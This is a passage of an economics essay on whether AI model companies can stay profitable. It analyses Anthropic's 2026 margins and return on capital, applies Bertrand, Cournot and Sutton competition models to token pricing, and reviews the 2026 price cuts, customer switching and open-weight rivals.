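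In the same quarter of 2026, Anthropic made an adjusted operating profit of 15% of revenue, while its closest rival, OpenAI, lost more than its entire revenue. The two companies may define "adjusted" differently, and their customers differ too. Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses that pay for what they use, while OpenAI serves many people who pay nothing.

Two Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Their accounts are useful because both companies publish open-weight models and charge low prices.

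| 2025 results | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | About 720 million yuan ($100 million) | About $79 million |
| Gross margin | About 41% | About 25% |
| Net loss | About 4.7 billion yuan | About $1.9 billion |
| Adjusted loss | About 3.2 billion yuan | About $250 million |

Most of MiniMax's net loss came from revaluing shares it had sold to early investors, much like the charge on Anthropic's notes. Even on the adjusted figures, Zhipu lost more than four times its revenue and MiniMax more than three times. Their combined revenue for a year was about the same as Anthropic's for one day in the third quarter of 2026.

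Both companies at least roughly doubled their revenue in 2025, and young companies often lose money, so we can't conclude much from their losses alone. Their gross margins are more informative. Selling cheap models left them between 25 and 41 cents of each dollar of revenue to pay for research, compared with 85 cents at Anthropic in the following half-year. But Anthropic's margin was about 12% in early 2025, so a small company's low margin may rise.

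### What return does Anthropic earn on its capital?

Return on invested capital is profit divided by invested capital, and both are hard to estimate for Anthropic. The rough estimates below multiply one quarter's operating result by four to get a yearly rate and, if there is a profit, deduct tax at 21%, the US federal rate. For a company this risky, 10% is a reasonable cost of capital to compare them with, though the actual cost could well be higher.

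Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, so it had used up or tied up $10 billion in the business. A balance-sheet figure would be lower, because accountants have already deducted past losses. At the second quarter's rate, Anthropic makes $3.9 billion a year, or $3.1 billion after tax, which is a 31% return on the $10 billion. At the third quarter's rate, it loses $2.3 billion a year, a return of −23%. Without the donation charge, the third quarter's return would be +45%.

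We exclude the unspent cash from this calculation because the business isn't using it yet. Including it would reduce the second quarter's return to 2%.

A capital base of $10 billion is implausibly small for a company that uses this much computing. Damodaran points out that the accounts show almost none of the investment in computing, as equipment spending or as capital on the balance sheet. Other companies have paid for the chips. Cape Fear Advisors describe one chip-leasing vehicle with about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom, a chip company, guarantees $29 billion.

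Airline analysts used to face the same problem. An airline that leased its planes seemed to need far less capital than one that had bought the same planes, so analysts multiplied the yearly aircraft rent by seven or eight and added the result to the airline's capital.

That multiple depends on how long the asset lasts and on the owner's financing rate. Suppose a plane costs 8, rents for 1 a year and has 15 years of use left. The owner needs 8/15 = 0.53 a year to recover the price and 0.48 a year to cover financing at 6%, which add up to about the rent.

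AI chips wear out or become obsolete much sooner, perhaps in five years, and lending against them is riskier. If the owner's money costs 10% a year and the chips cost three times their yearly rent, the owner needs 60% of the rent to recover the price over five years and 30% for financing, which leaves 10% for electricity and upkeep. So a multiple of 3 is about right for chips. Buildings and power connections last longer and would raise the multiple a little, while a larger electricity bill would lower it.

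Once we count rented chips as capital, we also have to count the return that their owners earn, because it is now part of the return on the total. That adds back 0.3 for each 1 of rent. In the second quarter, Anthropic's compute spending came to $22.4 billion a year:

- Capital: 3 × $22.4 billion + $10 billion = $77 billion
- Profit before tax: $3.9 billion + 0.3 × $22.4 billion = $10.6 billion
- After tax: $8.4 billion
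- Return: 8.4 / 77 = 11%

Compute spending in the third quarter ran at about $39 billion a year, which gives capital of $128 billion, an after-tax profit of $7.6 billion and a return of 6%. The choice of multiple has a modest effect on the return. A multiple of 2 would put the second quarter's return at 12%, and a multiple of 4 would put it at 10%. A higher multiple gives the chip owners' return more weight in the total, which moves the result towards the 7.9% after-tax return we assumed for them.

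Second-quarter economic profit is about $2.1 billion at an annual rate with or without the rent, if the $10 billion costs 10% and the rented chips cost 7.9% after tax. The result was almost the same for Goedhart and Gupta's two companies.

The remaining adjustment treats past research as an investment. This time compute rent stays an ordinary expense, except for the part spent on research. Subtracting the cost of serving customers from total compute suggests that Anthropic spent about $1.5 billion on research compute in the third quarter of 2025, $2.0 billion in the fourth, and then $2.6 billion, $3.9 billion and $7.4 billion in the first three quarters of 2026. The two figures for 2025 are partly guesses. The estimates exclude research staff, whose cost isn't clear from the published figures.

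We also need to decide how long the research keeps its value. Cape Fear Advisors note that models released in the six months to 30 September earned over 80% of third-quarter revenue, so it can't be long. Suppose that each quarter's research loses its value evenly over the following nine months. For the third quarter of 2026:

- Take the $7.4 billion of research out of the quarter's costs.
- Charge a third of each of the previous three quarters' research instead, or $2.8 billion.
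- The operating result changes from a loss of $0.57 billion to a profit of $4.0 billion, or $12.7 billion a year after tax.
- Research that still has value adds $10.9 billion to capital, for a total of about $21 billion.

The return is then about 61%, and the same steps give 55% for the second quarter. (The original $10 billion already includes some money that went on research, so these figures count it twice and are slightly too low.)

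| What counts as capital | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised and no longer held | 31% | −23% |
| The same, plus rented compute | 11% | 6% |
| The same as the first row, plus past research compute | 55% | 61% |

Anthropic's return on capital ranges from among the best in the world to worse than an airline's, depending on the row and the quarter. The middle row is the fairest comparison with airlines because it counts the machines regardless of who owns them. On that measure, Anthropic earned roughly its cost of capital in the second quarter and less in the third, although excluding the donation charge would bring the third-quarter return back to about 11%.

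The bottom row is the least reliable because it depends on research spending continuing to rise. If Anthropic held that spending at $7.4 billion a quarter, the yearly charge for past research would catch up with it within nine months. With everything else as it was in the third quarter, the $0.57 billion loss would return, and the return on capital would fall from 61% to about −9%.

A single year would be weak evidence even if everyone agreed on the method. Micron went from a large profit one year to a large loss the next, and Anthropic went from an operating profit to an operating loss in one quarter.

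Most of the capital also isn't in place yet. If the $69.8 billion that Anthropic owes over the 12 months from September 2026 were all rent, the capital behind it would be about $209 billion at the multiple of 3, against $118 billion for the compute Anthropic was renting in the third quarter. Anthropic has also begun to buy chips for data centres that other companies operate, which Tully describes as a hybrid approach. Chips and similar equipment make up around 80% of a data centre's cost, so more of this capital will appear on Anthropic's balance sheet. The return in the top row will then fall even if the business earns as much as before.

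## Does competition push the price of a model down to the cost of running it?

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sold tokens for about seven times what they cost to produce. If AI companies are like airlines, that margin can't last, because rivals will undercut one another until the price barely covers the cost of serving the next customer. This has happened quickly with older models but not yet with the newest ones, although OpenAI and Anthropic cut many of their prices between July and October 2026.

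### Two sellers with identical models

In 1883 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand pointed out that two sellers are enough to eliminate each other's profits if their products are identical and customers always choose the cheaper one. The two airlines that kept cutting fares on the same route were in this position.

Suppose companies A and B sell models that customers can't tell apart. Running a model costs $1 per million tokens in electricity and other daily expenses, and both companies have more chips than they need. Customers would use 14 trillion tokens a day if tokens were free, and 1 trillion fewer for every $1 added to the price per million.

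At $6 per million, customers buy 8 trillion tokens. Each company sells half of them and makes $5 on each million, or $20 million a day. If A cuts its price to $5.90, it gets all the customers and makes $39.7 million. B now sells nothing, so it cuts to $5.80. Each has a reason to keep undercutting the other until the price reaches $1. Customers then buy 13 trillion tokens, and neither company earns anything to pay for its chips, staff or training.

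A gains from its first price cut only if B is slow to respond. If B matches it the same day, each company sells 4.05 trillion tokens and makes $19.8 million, slightly less than before. Companies that can see each other's prices may therefore keep them unchanged for a long time.

### Too few chips

In 1838, the French mathematician Augustin Cournot assumed that sellers compete over how much to produce. This assumption suits industries where companies must arrange capacity long before they sell it.

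Suppose A and B must rent chips in advance, at $1 a day for the capacity to serve a million tokens a day, and that running the model costs another $1 per million tokens. Each has rented enough chips to serve 4 trillion tokens a day. At $6 per million tokens, customers want exactly 8 trillion, so every chip is busy. If A cuts its price to $5.90, more customers want to buy from it, but it has no chips to serve them. It still sells 4 trillion tokens and makes $19.6 million a day before paying for chips, instead of $20 million. If it raises its price to $7, it sells only 3 trillion and makes $18 million. So the price stays at $6, and each company makes $16 million a day after paying $4 million for chips.

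Neither company would gain by renting more chips. If A rented enough for 5 trillion tokens, the price would have to fall to about $5 to keep them all busy, and A's profit after rent would drop to about $15 million.

The economists David Kreps and José Scheinkman showed in 1983 that these two theories fit together. Sellers who first build capacity and then undercut each other as freely as Bertrand's end up at Cournot's price, at least under their assumption about which customers the cheaper seller serves first. The margin shrinks as more sellers join, but it doesn't vanish:

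| Sellers | Tokens each sells per day | Price per million | Daily profit of each, after chip rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 trillion | $6 | $16 million |
| 3 | 3 trillion | $5 | $9 million |
| 5 | 2 trillion | $4 | $4 million |

The full cost in this example, including chips, is $2 per million tokens, so even with five sellers the price is double the cost. But this depends on the sellers not adding too much capacity. If two companies each rented enough chips for the whole market, the price would fall to $1 and each would lose $13 million a day in rent. Owners of fibre networks lost money in much the same way.

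Chips were scarce in 2026, and Anthropic had to rent about half of its third-quarter compute at short notice. These conditions are closer to Cournot's model of competition than to Bertrand's.

### One better model

A company can also charge more than its rivals because its model is better. If a customer values company A's model at $5 more per million tokens than company B's, A can charge almost $5 more than B, even if B sells at cost and both have plenty of chips.

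The Toulouse School of Economics paper *How should AI be priced?* describes a theoretical market in which a company with a better, proprietary model faces a cheap open-weight rival. Customers with simple needs leave for the open-weight model, and those with the most demanding needs stay. Customers in between might go either way, so the company does best by cutting the prices they pay.

### Old capabilities get cheap, the best model doesn't

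Epoch AI tracked how much a customer had to pay for a model that could reach given scores on six benchmarks, or standard tests. The price fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the score. For GPT-4's level on PhD-level science questions, it fell by a factor of 40 a year. The fastest falls were all recent when Epoch AI published this in 2025, and it wasn't sure they would continue.

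Over longer periods the fall has been slower. *AI Models Are the New Rebar* reports that GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens in early 2023, and that three years later a customer could get the same performance for under $0.10. That is a 300-fold fall, or about 7-fold a year, compared with 40-fold a year over shorter periods. The Toulouse economists estimate a fall of about 90% in the first 16 months after GPT-4, which is slower still. Part of the difference comes from the tests used. A small model may match GPT-4 on science questions but be worse at many other things, so a single benchmark can exaggerate how cheap a true replacement is. But even the slowest of these estimates is a fall of more than 80% a year, which supports Patel's point that a company would soon lose its margin if it stopped training.

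The price of the best model fell by two-thirds, from $30 per million input tokens for GPT-4 to $10 in 2026, while the price of GPT-4's abilities fell 300-fold. In May 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both charged $5 for their flagships and Google charged $2, according to a comparison by the venture investor Tunguz. By then, OpenAI's flagship price had fallen and risen again, and Google had raised the price of all its models. Anthropic then released Claude Fable 5 in June at $10, and OpenAI charged the same for GPT-6 Astra in September.

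The cheaper product lines that companies keep updating fall between these extremes. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that, from 2020 to 2026, the price of economy models halved every 1.10 years and that of mid-range models every 1.55 years. The buyer of an economy model therefore pays about 47% less each year and usually gets a better model.

The average price customers pay depends on which models they choose. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied prices on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use hundreds of models. Throughout 2025 the average price stayed near $1 per million input tokens and between $2 and $4 per million output tokens. Old models became much cheaper, but customers kept moving to better ones.

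The average price per token fell in 2026. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, cites data from the software company Vercel, whose customers paid 43% as much per token in October as in April, though their total spending rose.

### What a job costs

List prices are hard to compare because customers pay different rates for different kinds of token. An agent, a program that uses a model to carry out a job in many steps, sends the whole record of its work back to the model at each step. Companies store the text they have already processed and charge less for reading it again. This cached input makes up most of the tokens in long coding jobs.

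The last column of the table shows the cost of a hypothetical job with 5 million cached tokens, 200,000 new input tokens and 50,000 output tokens. Prices are in dollars per million tokens and come from Woolf, except for GPT-6.1 Terra, whose price comes from the Chinese business outlet Yicai (吕 (2026), in *Anthropic交表同日，OpenAI新模型价格砍半*).

| Model and date of price in 2026 | New input | Output | Cached input | Cost of the job |
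|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 10 | 50 | 1.00 | $9.50 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September | 10 | 50 | 0.25 | $5.75 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September | 4 | 20 | 0.20 | $2.80 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, September | 2 | 10 | 0.10 | $1.40 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, October | 1 | 5 | 0.05 | $0.70 |
| GPT-6 Luna, September | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.01 | $0.10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (open-weight), April | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.0028 | $0.06 |

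Astra and Fable 5.1 have the same list prices for new input and output, but the invented job costs 65% more on Astra. Estimates of the savings from Fable 5.1's cheaper cached input vary widely. Woolf estimates 70% to 75% for coding agents, while Anthropic estimates about 25% for typical work and up to 45% for agents, according to Forkast. Woolf seems to assume that cached input makes up nearly all of the cost because it makes up nearly all of the tokens. In the invented job, cached input is 95% of the tokens but only 53% of the cost on Fable 5, which charged $1 for it, and switching to Fable 5.1 saves 39%.

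The table also leaves out differences in how many tokens models need for the same task. A weaker model may take more steps or fail and start again. A model with a higher token price can therefore be better value, and PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) argues that this is Anthropic's advantage. The cost per task can also fall faster than the token price. OpenAI halved the price of Terra, but it says a task on one test of professional work costs about a third as much as it did with Terra's predecessor.

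These sums are small next to the cost of the people involved. The job costs $8.10 more on Astra than on GPT-6.1 Sol. For a programmer who costs $100 an hour, Astra is the better buy if it saves five minutes of checking. A company that translates millions of product descriptions has nobody checking each one, so it has much less reason to pay extra.

### Do customers leave for a cheaper model?

Demirer and colleagues had daily usage figures from OpenRouter for 2025 and records of how individual firms used models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, from 2023 to mid-2025. Two of the four economists work at Microsoft and a third has a post at Amazon, both of which sell access to models.

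Companies with closed models hardly competed on price that year. Weighted by usage, prices changed in 0.9% of weekly observations for closed models, against 10.5% for open-weight models. When Anthropic replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude 4 Sonnet, for example, it charged almost the same price. One would expect this from sellers who know that a rival can match any price cut.

Customers still switched models often. None of the ten most used models in December 2025 had existed ten months earlier, and Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the marketplace at some point in the year. But many customers switched between models from the same company. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while use of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash barely changed.

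On Azure, the share of firms that used more than one model in a month rose from about 25% to 50% in two years. Most of these firms still sent over 90% of their work to a single model, so Demirer and colleagues think they were mainly trying out the others. Azure sold few closed models except OpenAI's at the time, so these data are weak evidence about customers switching between rival companies.

The study's estimate of price sensitivity comes from open-weight models, because many hosting companies sell the same one at widely different prices. When a host cut its price by 10%, its sales rose by about 12% and its revenue by only about 1%. Bertrand would have expected the host to win every customer.

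The response is this weak because hosts differ in speed and reliability, and because the estimate uses price changes from one day to the next, which many customers won't notice. A host with such loyal customers could raise its price to about ten times its cost, so customers are probably much more sensitive to price over several months. The estimate also doesn't measure how many customers OpenAI would win from Anthropic by cutting its prices, since the two sell different models.

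In early December 2025, OpenAI took about 60% of what first-time business buyers spent on AI and Anthropic about 40%. By March 2026, Anthropic's share had risen to over 73%, according to Axios' *The AI spending flip* (2026), which used data from the corporate card company Ramp. Preferences can change within months, but these buyers had no existing supplier, so the figures are weak evidence of how hard it is to leave one.

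Low prices didn't help Google much. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a report on business spending, estimates that Google's share of spending on model APIs fell from 21% to 9% in a year, while Anthropic's rose from 40% to 55% and OpenAI's from 27% to 31%. In May Google's flagship model cost less than half as much as Anthropic's or OpenAI's. Menlo owns shares in Anthropic, which is a reason for some caution about its figures, but Axios's figures also show Anthropic gaining among businesses.

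### Routing software and agents

To change models, a business has to edit two lines of code and check that the new model does the work as well. Suppose this costs $100,000 in engineers' time, and the new model would cut the business's AI bill by 30%. A business that spends $10,000 a month on AI would need almost three years to recover the cost, and the new model will be obsolete long before then. A business that spends $1 million a month would recover it in ten days.

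About 1% of businesses account for 80% of what Ramp's customers pay OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*. So most of the revenue comes from large customers, who could most easily justify switching.

Routing software makes switching even easier. It sits between a customer's programs and the models, and can send each request to whichever model is cheapest or best for it. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* lists software companies that now build routing into their products, including Vercel, the coding tool Cursor, the data company Databricks and Ramp. Stripe, a payments company, was reportedly in talks to buy OpenRouter for about $10 billion. Woolf notes that programmers using coding tools that work with any model, such as OpenCode and Zed, can try a new model on the same code by changing a single setting.

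Model companies have responded by selling the agent as well as the model. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are the main examples. Menlo estimates that businesses' spending on the labs' own coding agents grew from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year, while the rest of the coding market grew from about $3.4 billion to $10 billion. Programmers who leave Claude Code have to replace a tool they use all day and change the instructions and habits they have built around it. This is a real obstacle, but probably a far smaller one than moving a company's data out of AWS. A business that has trained a customized version of one company's model usually can't take it elsewhere, though *AI Models Are the New Rebar* says this affects only a small fraction of users.

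### Open-weight models

Anyone with enough chips can host an open-weight model, so its price should be close to the cost of running it. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar test scores. Even so, open-weight models' share of usage on OpenRouter fell from a peak of about 45% in August 2025 to only about a quarter in December.

*The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026) finds that open-weight models' share of paid tokens on OpenRouter rose from 32% in January 2026 to 70% in October. But they brought in only 28% of the money, because a million tokens cost $0.084 on average from an open-weight model and $0.52 from a closed one.

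Open-weight models have a larger share of usage on OpenRouter than in the wider market, because developers go there specifically to find them and can buy Claude or GPT directly. Among the businesses that Menlo covers, open-weight models have 19% of usage and 4% of spending. These figures imply that they cost about 80% less per token than closed models, which is similar to the discount on OpenRouter.

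The gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones depends on the test. Nicolas cites an Epoch AI estimate from May 2026 that the gap has averaged four months since January, up from three months before that. GPT-5 was OpenAI's main model for about four months. OpenAI and Anthropic release a leading model about every eight weeks, so they have usually replaced a model by the time an open-weight rival catches up with it.

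Customers use much less capable models for translation and role play than for programming, according to Demirer and colleagues, and they lose little by choosing an open-weight model for that work. Price has also begun to matter to businesses with large bills. Ars Technica reported in August 2026 that cost-conscious customers from Silicon Valley to Europe were switching to models from the Chinese developers Moonshot and DeepSeek (*OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground*).

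The premium that customers pay for closed models over open ones has fallen from $0.93 per million tokens to $0.44, so developers of closed models would need to sell more than twice as many tokens to collect the same total premium. Nicolas argues that closed models have kept their advantage because customers now pay 6.2 times as much for them as for open models, up from 4.3 times in January. But that ratio is the wrong measure, because companies pay for research in dollars. Some of the fall in average prices probably reflects agents, which use a lot of cheap cached input.

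### The price cuts of 2026

OpenAI was considering large price cuts as early as June, because it expected Anthropic to make them, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Weighs Significant Price Cuts in Rivalry With Anthropic* (2026). The main changes followed over the next few months, with prices per million tokens of new input and output:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 30 July | OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 Luna from $1 and $6 to $0.20 and $1.20 |
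| 21 August | OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 Sol from $5 and $30 to $4 and $20, until at least 21 November |
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Fable 5.1 at Fable 5's price, with cached input 75% cheaper |
| 22 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol at $2 and $10 and GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 and $0.50; Anthropic releases Opus 5.5 at $4 and $20, down from $5 and $25 for Opus 5 |
| 29 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6.1 Sol, with cached input at half of GPT-6 Sol's price |
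| 26 October | OpenAI releases GPT-6.1 Terra at $1 and $5, half its predecessor's price |

Most of these come from Woolf's timeline, and the end date of the August offer comes from AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026). The deepest cuts were to small and mid-range models. The price of output from OpenAI's Luna models fell 92% in three months, while the list price of the top models stayed at $10 and $50. This is close to the pricing that is optimal in the Toulouse model for a company that faces open-weight rivals.

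OpenAI and Anthropic both say that they were passing on lower costs. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) says that GPT-5.6 helped make itself cheaper to run. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI attributed September's prices to improvements in inference and caching. Anthropic gave a similar reason for Opus 5.5. Woolf doubts that efficiency alone explains an 80% cut. OpenAI's chart of quality against cost per task shows that, without the cut, Luna would have been a worse deal than the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro.

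Both explanations can be right, because competition determines how much of a cost saving reaches customers. In the example with plenty of chips, when the cost of producing a million tokens falls by $1, the price falls by the full $1. With two sellers and scarce chips, the price falls by about 67 cents.

So far the price cuts don't seem to have reduced Anthropic's margin. Using the amended prospectus, Nicolas puts the cost of revenue at $4.8 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Subtracting the first half leaves a cost of about $2.4 billion on revenue of about $17 billion for the third quarter, a gross margin of about 86%, compared with 85% in the first half. But Anthropic made its largest cut on 22 September, so the third quarter includes only nine days of it.

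OpenAI's revenue grew faster after it cut its prices, rising almost 50% in the third quarter, to $10 billion, after growing 18% in the second. Bloomberg attributed the increase to new models, price cuts and a bigger push into agents, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). OpenAI also won business customers who wanted something cheaper than Claude, according to third-party data that the Wall Street Journal cited and the Chinese site Jinrongjie (金融界) summarized in *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026).

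Anthropic's growth slowed to nearly the same rate over that quarter, but it added about $5.4 billion of revenue, more than OpenAI's $3.3 billion. Anthropic counts all of its sales through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its share of some of them. This looks more like two companies sharing a growing market than one taking the other's customers, as an airline does when it undercuts a rival on a route with a fixed number of passengers.

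The market has since grown much more slowly in dollars. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) reports, using Ramp's data, that spending by the heaviest spenders peaked in July. Total spending reached a new high in October, but Kharazian found it had risen only 1.65% in a month. Spending on tokens grew 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic, while the average price of a token fell 21%, so customers bought roughly 28% more tokens for about 1% more money.

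A company that sells $100 of tokens at a gross margin of 85% spends $15 on serving them and earns $85 in gross profit. If its price falls 21% and it sells 28% more tokens, revenue rises to $101, serving costs rise to about $19, and gross profit falls to about $82. The company can absorb that drop as long as it doesn't happen every month, and lower serving costs could offset it. An airline would lose far more if it cut fares by 21%.

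### Fare war or lasting premium?

Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, sees a price war. He told Fortune that the price cuts were reducing both companies' ability to profit from their models (Nolan, 2026, *What AI slowdown?*). He also thinks optimistic investors are wrong to assume that better models will sell for ever higher prices, because successful technologies normally get cheaper as they spread. OpenAI and Anthropic released their cheaper models within hours of each other on 22 September, which supports his view that this is a price war.

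Nicolas thinks the premium will last but will keep moving to a newer model. Ramp's data gives this some support, since Opus, Fable, Sol and Astra took 69.5% of spending in October, up from 67.7% in September. But the prices of some of these models had just fallen sharply, so the data is better evidence that customers prefer capable models than that they will pay top prices.

Chip scarcity helps keep prices up, but it can't easily explain why closed models cost six times as much as open-weight ones. Companies that host open-weight models need chips too, so scarcity should raise their prices as well. Some closed models are probably larger and cost more to run, which would explain part of the gap. The rest must come mostly from quality or customers' trust in the seller.

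Quality leads have become very short. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September at $10 and $50. On 29 September it released GPT-6.1 Sol, which Woolf found comparable, at a fifth of the price. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 three weeks after Fable 5.1, at 40% of Fable 5.1's list price, and says that it performs at the same level. Each company undercut its own best model within a month, before any open-weight developer could catch up.

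I think this makes the newest model's price a poor guide to the profit it will earn. Prices are well above marginal cost, so for now the comparison with an airline route at the bottom of a fare war is wrong. But a company has only weeks or months to sell at the highest price. Competition has pushed it to offer nearly the same quality for much less soon afterwards. The company's margin then depends on whether serving costs fall as fast as prices, as Anthropic's seem to have done up to September.

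More sellers and more chips would both make it harder to keep prices above the cost of running the models. Kharazian expects SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, to become a third major competitor. In October, 6.3% of Ramp's business customers paid for SpaceXAI's products, up 2.2 percentage points in a month. The company also has a very large supply of compute. In the Cournot example, a third seller lowers the price from $6 to $5 and each company's profit from $16 million to $9 million.

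## Can a few model companies stay ahead and keep their profits?

Every extra seller lowers the profit of the others, so margins at the frontier depend on how many companies can afford to stay there. The economist John Sutton explained why some industries support only a few companies however large the market grows. Under his theory, model companies have better prospects than airlines, because research improves a model far more than extra spending improves a flight. But a few companies can still spend everything they earn on trying to outdo one another.

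### Why research keeps the number of companies small

*The Biotechnology Sector* (Sheldon, 2008) starts from an industry in which every company pays the same fixed cost to enter, such as building a factory, and sells the same product. If customers spend S a year in total and N companies engage in Cournot competition, in which each chooses how much to produce, each makes a gross profit of S / N². New companies enter until the gross profit would no longer cover the fixed cost F, so the industry supports about √(S / F) companies. With the same fixed cost, a market 100 times larger supports ten times as many companies.

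Sutton pointed out that companies often choose how much to spend on research or advertising to make customers prefer their products. Economists call this spending an endogenous sunk cost because the company chooses the amount and can't get the money back if the plan fails. As the market grows, winning a larger share is worth more, so every company spends more and the cost of competing rises with the market.

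In a standard version of the model, a company's gross profit is:

S × [1 − 1 / (1/(N − 1) + q)]²

Here q is the quality of the company's product divided by the quality of its rivals' products. When all the products are equally good, q is 1 and the formula gives S / N² again.

Suppose customers spend $90 billion a year on models and three equally good companies share the market, each making a gross profit of $10 billion. A company whose model is 1% better makes about $0.27 billion more. Suppose also that a 1% better model takes 4% more research. If each company spends $5 billion on research, the improvement costs $0.20 billion, so all three spend more. They stop raising their spending at $6.7 billion each, where a further 1% improvement costs as much as it earns, and each company keeps $3.3 billion. With a fourth company in the market, each would make only $5.6 billion in gross profit and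 spend $6.3 billion on research, so no fourth company enters.

Now let the market grow tenfold:

| | $90 billion market | $900 billion market, research cost fixed | $900 billion market, companies choose research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of companies | 3 | 11 | 3 |
| Gross profit of each | $10 billion | $7.4 billion | $100 billion |
| Research by each | $6.7 billion | $6.7 billion | $66.7 billion |
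| What each keeps | $3.3 billion | $0.8 billion | $33.3 billion |

In this economic model, the three companies keep more of their gross profit when the product is harder to improve. If a 1% better language model took only 2.7% more research, there would still be three companies, but each would spend its whole gross profit on research.

*Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (Sutton 2007, first published in 1991) tests the theory on advertising by comparing twenty food and drink markets in six countries. Markets for products that companies hardly advertise, such as salt and sugar, behave like the simple case, while markets for heavily advertised products stay concentrated even in large countries. Later studies have supported most of Sutton's predictions. The theory predicts only a minimum level of concentration, as the survey *Where Are We in the Competition-Innovation Debate?* notes, so an industry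 can be more concentrated than that.

Sheldon applies the theory to the genetically modified crop industry, which is a little like the model business. Six companies ran over 80% of American crop trials after 1998. American biotechnology companies spent the equivalent of 71% of their sales on research between 1996 and 2000, compared with 10.5% for drug companies.

### Why a busy air route is different

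The number of companies that can survive also depends on whether better quality raises the cost of developing the product or the cost of serving each customer. In *Natural Oligopolies*, Shaked and Sutton (1983) worked out when any number of companies can survive side by side. The condition depends on what customers would choose if every company charged only the cost of serving one more customer. If the best product costs little more to supply than a poor one, everybody would choose the best, and only a few companies could last. If better quality raises the cost of serving each customer, some people would still choose the cheaper product, leaving room for many sellers.

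An airline that fits wider seats carries fewer passengers on every flight, so it bears most of the cost of better quality again each time a plane departs. Many passengers would rather have a lower fare. When a route gets busier, no airline can make its flights everyone's first choice by spending more, and other airlines add flights. A hub is a partial exception, because a larger network makes every ticket more useful.

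A model company does its research once and sells the result to every customer, which fits Sutton's theory well. Reasoning models fit it less well, since they give better answers partly by using more tokens per answer. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that if most of the growth in computing goes to answering users instead of training, the cost per customer rises and smaller companies have more room to compete. This would make model companies more like airlines. That shift hadn't happened at Anthropic by mid-2026, when less than a third of its compute went to serving customers.

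Concentration has fallen in model services but risen among consumers. Du finds that an index of concentration in model services fell by 54% in three years, from 4,558 to about 2,090, as OpenAI's share dropped from 65% to 34%. The index is the sum of the squares of the companies' percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. Du calls the market moderately concentrated, but the 2023 American merger guidelines count a score above 1,800 as highly concentrated, and the top four companies still had 81% of the market. Fideres' *The AI Boom Is Following a Familiar Script* puts the combined consumer usage of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini at about 91% in 2026, up from 85% a year earlier. Both trends are compatible with Sutton's theory, which allows OpenAI to lose its early dominance as long as only a few companies remain.

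### What might protect a leader

The cost of training keeps most companies out. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) found that this cost was growing 2.4-fold a year and projected that a single training run would cost over $1 billion by 2027, which few companies or governments could pay. But followers may be able to spend less. Du finds a 63-fold gap in training costs between American and Chinese developers and attributes it to more efficient model designs, not cheaper inputs. The real gap is probably smaller, because published costs for Chinese models often leave out failed experiments. Still, the best open-weight models have stayed only about four months behind the frontier.

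Access to compute protects existing companies while chips are scarce, since a newcomer with money may find that others have already reserved the data centres. Narayanan and Kapur expect the shortage to end as companies build more data centres and find ways to use less compute. The leaders' long contracts would then be a burden instead of a protection. Narayanan and Kapur also note that OpenAI and Anthropic often rent their compute from companies that sell competing models.

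Products built on a model are harder to swap than the model itself. According to *Anthropic，撑起AI下半场* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Claude Code was earning $2.5 billion a year by February 2026, nine months after its commercial launch, and was writing about 4% of the public code changes on GitHub, the main site where programmers share code. Narayanan and Kapur think the model companies' best chance is to go further in this direction. They describe Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, as perhaps the first major product designed to act like a digital worker. An assistant that works with every team would pick up knowledge that exists nowhere else in the business, which the business would lose by replacing it. However, Microsoft and others already sell the software in which businesses keep their records, and OpenAI's marketplace of add-ons, the GPT Store, failed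 to tie customers in.

How much customers lose by switching to another company's model depends on how much of their experience carries over. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a business that builds an application on one company's model, gets better at adapting it over time, and is then offered a rival's model. Suppose that adapting any model costs $1 million the first time, and adapting the next version of the same model costs $400,000. If none of the experience carries over, the rival has to be more than $600,000 cheaper to win the customer. If half of it carries over, adapting the rival's model costs $700,000, and the rival has to be more than $300,000 cheaper. Routing software and common standards help more of the experience carry over.

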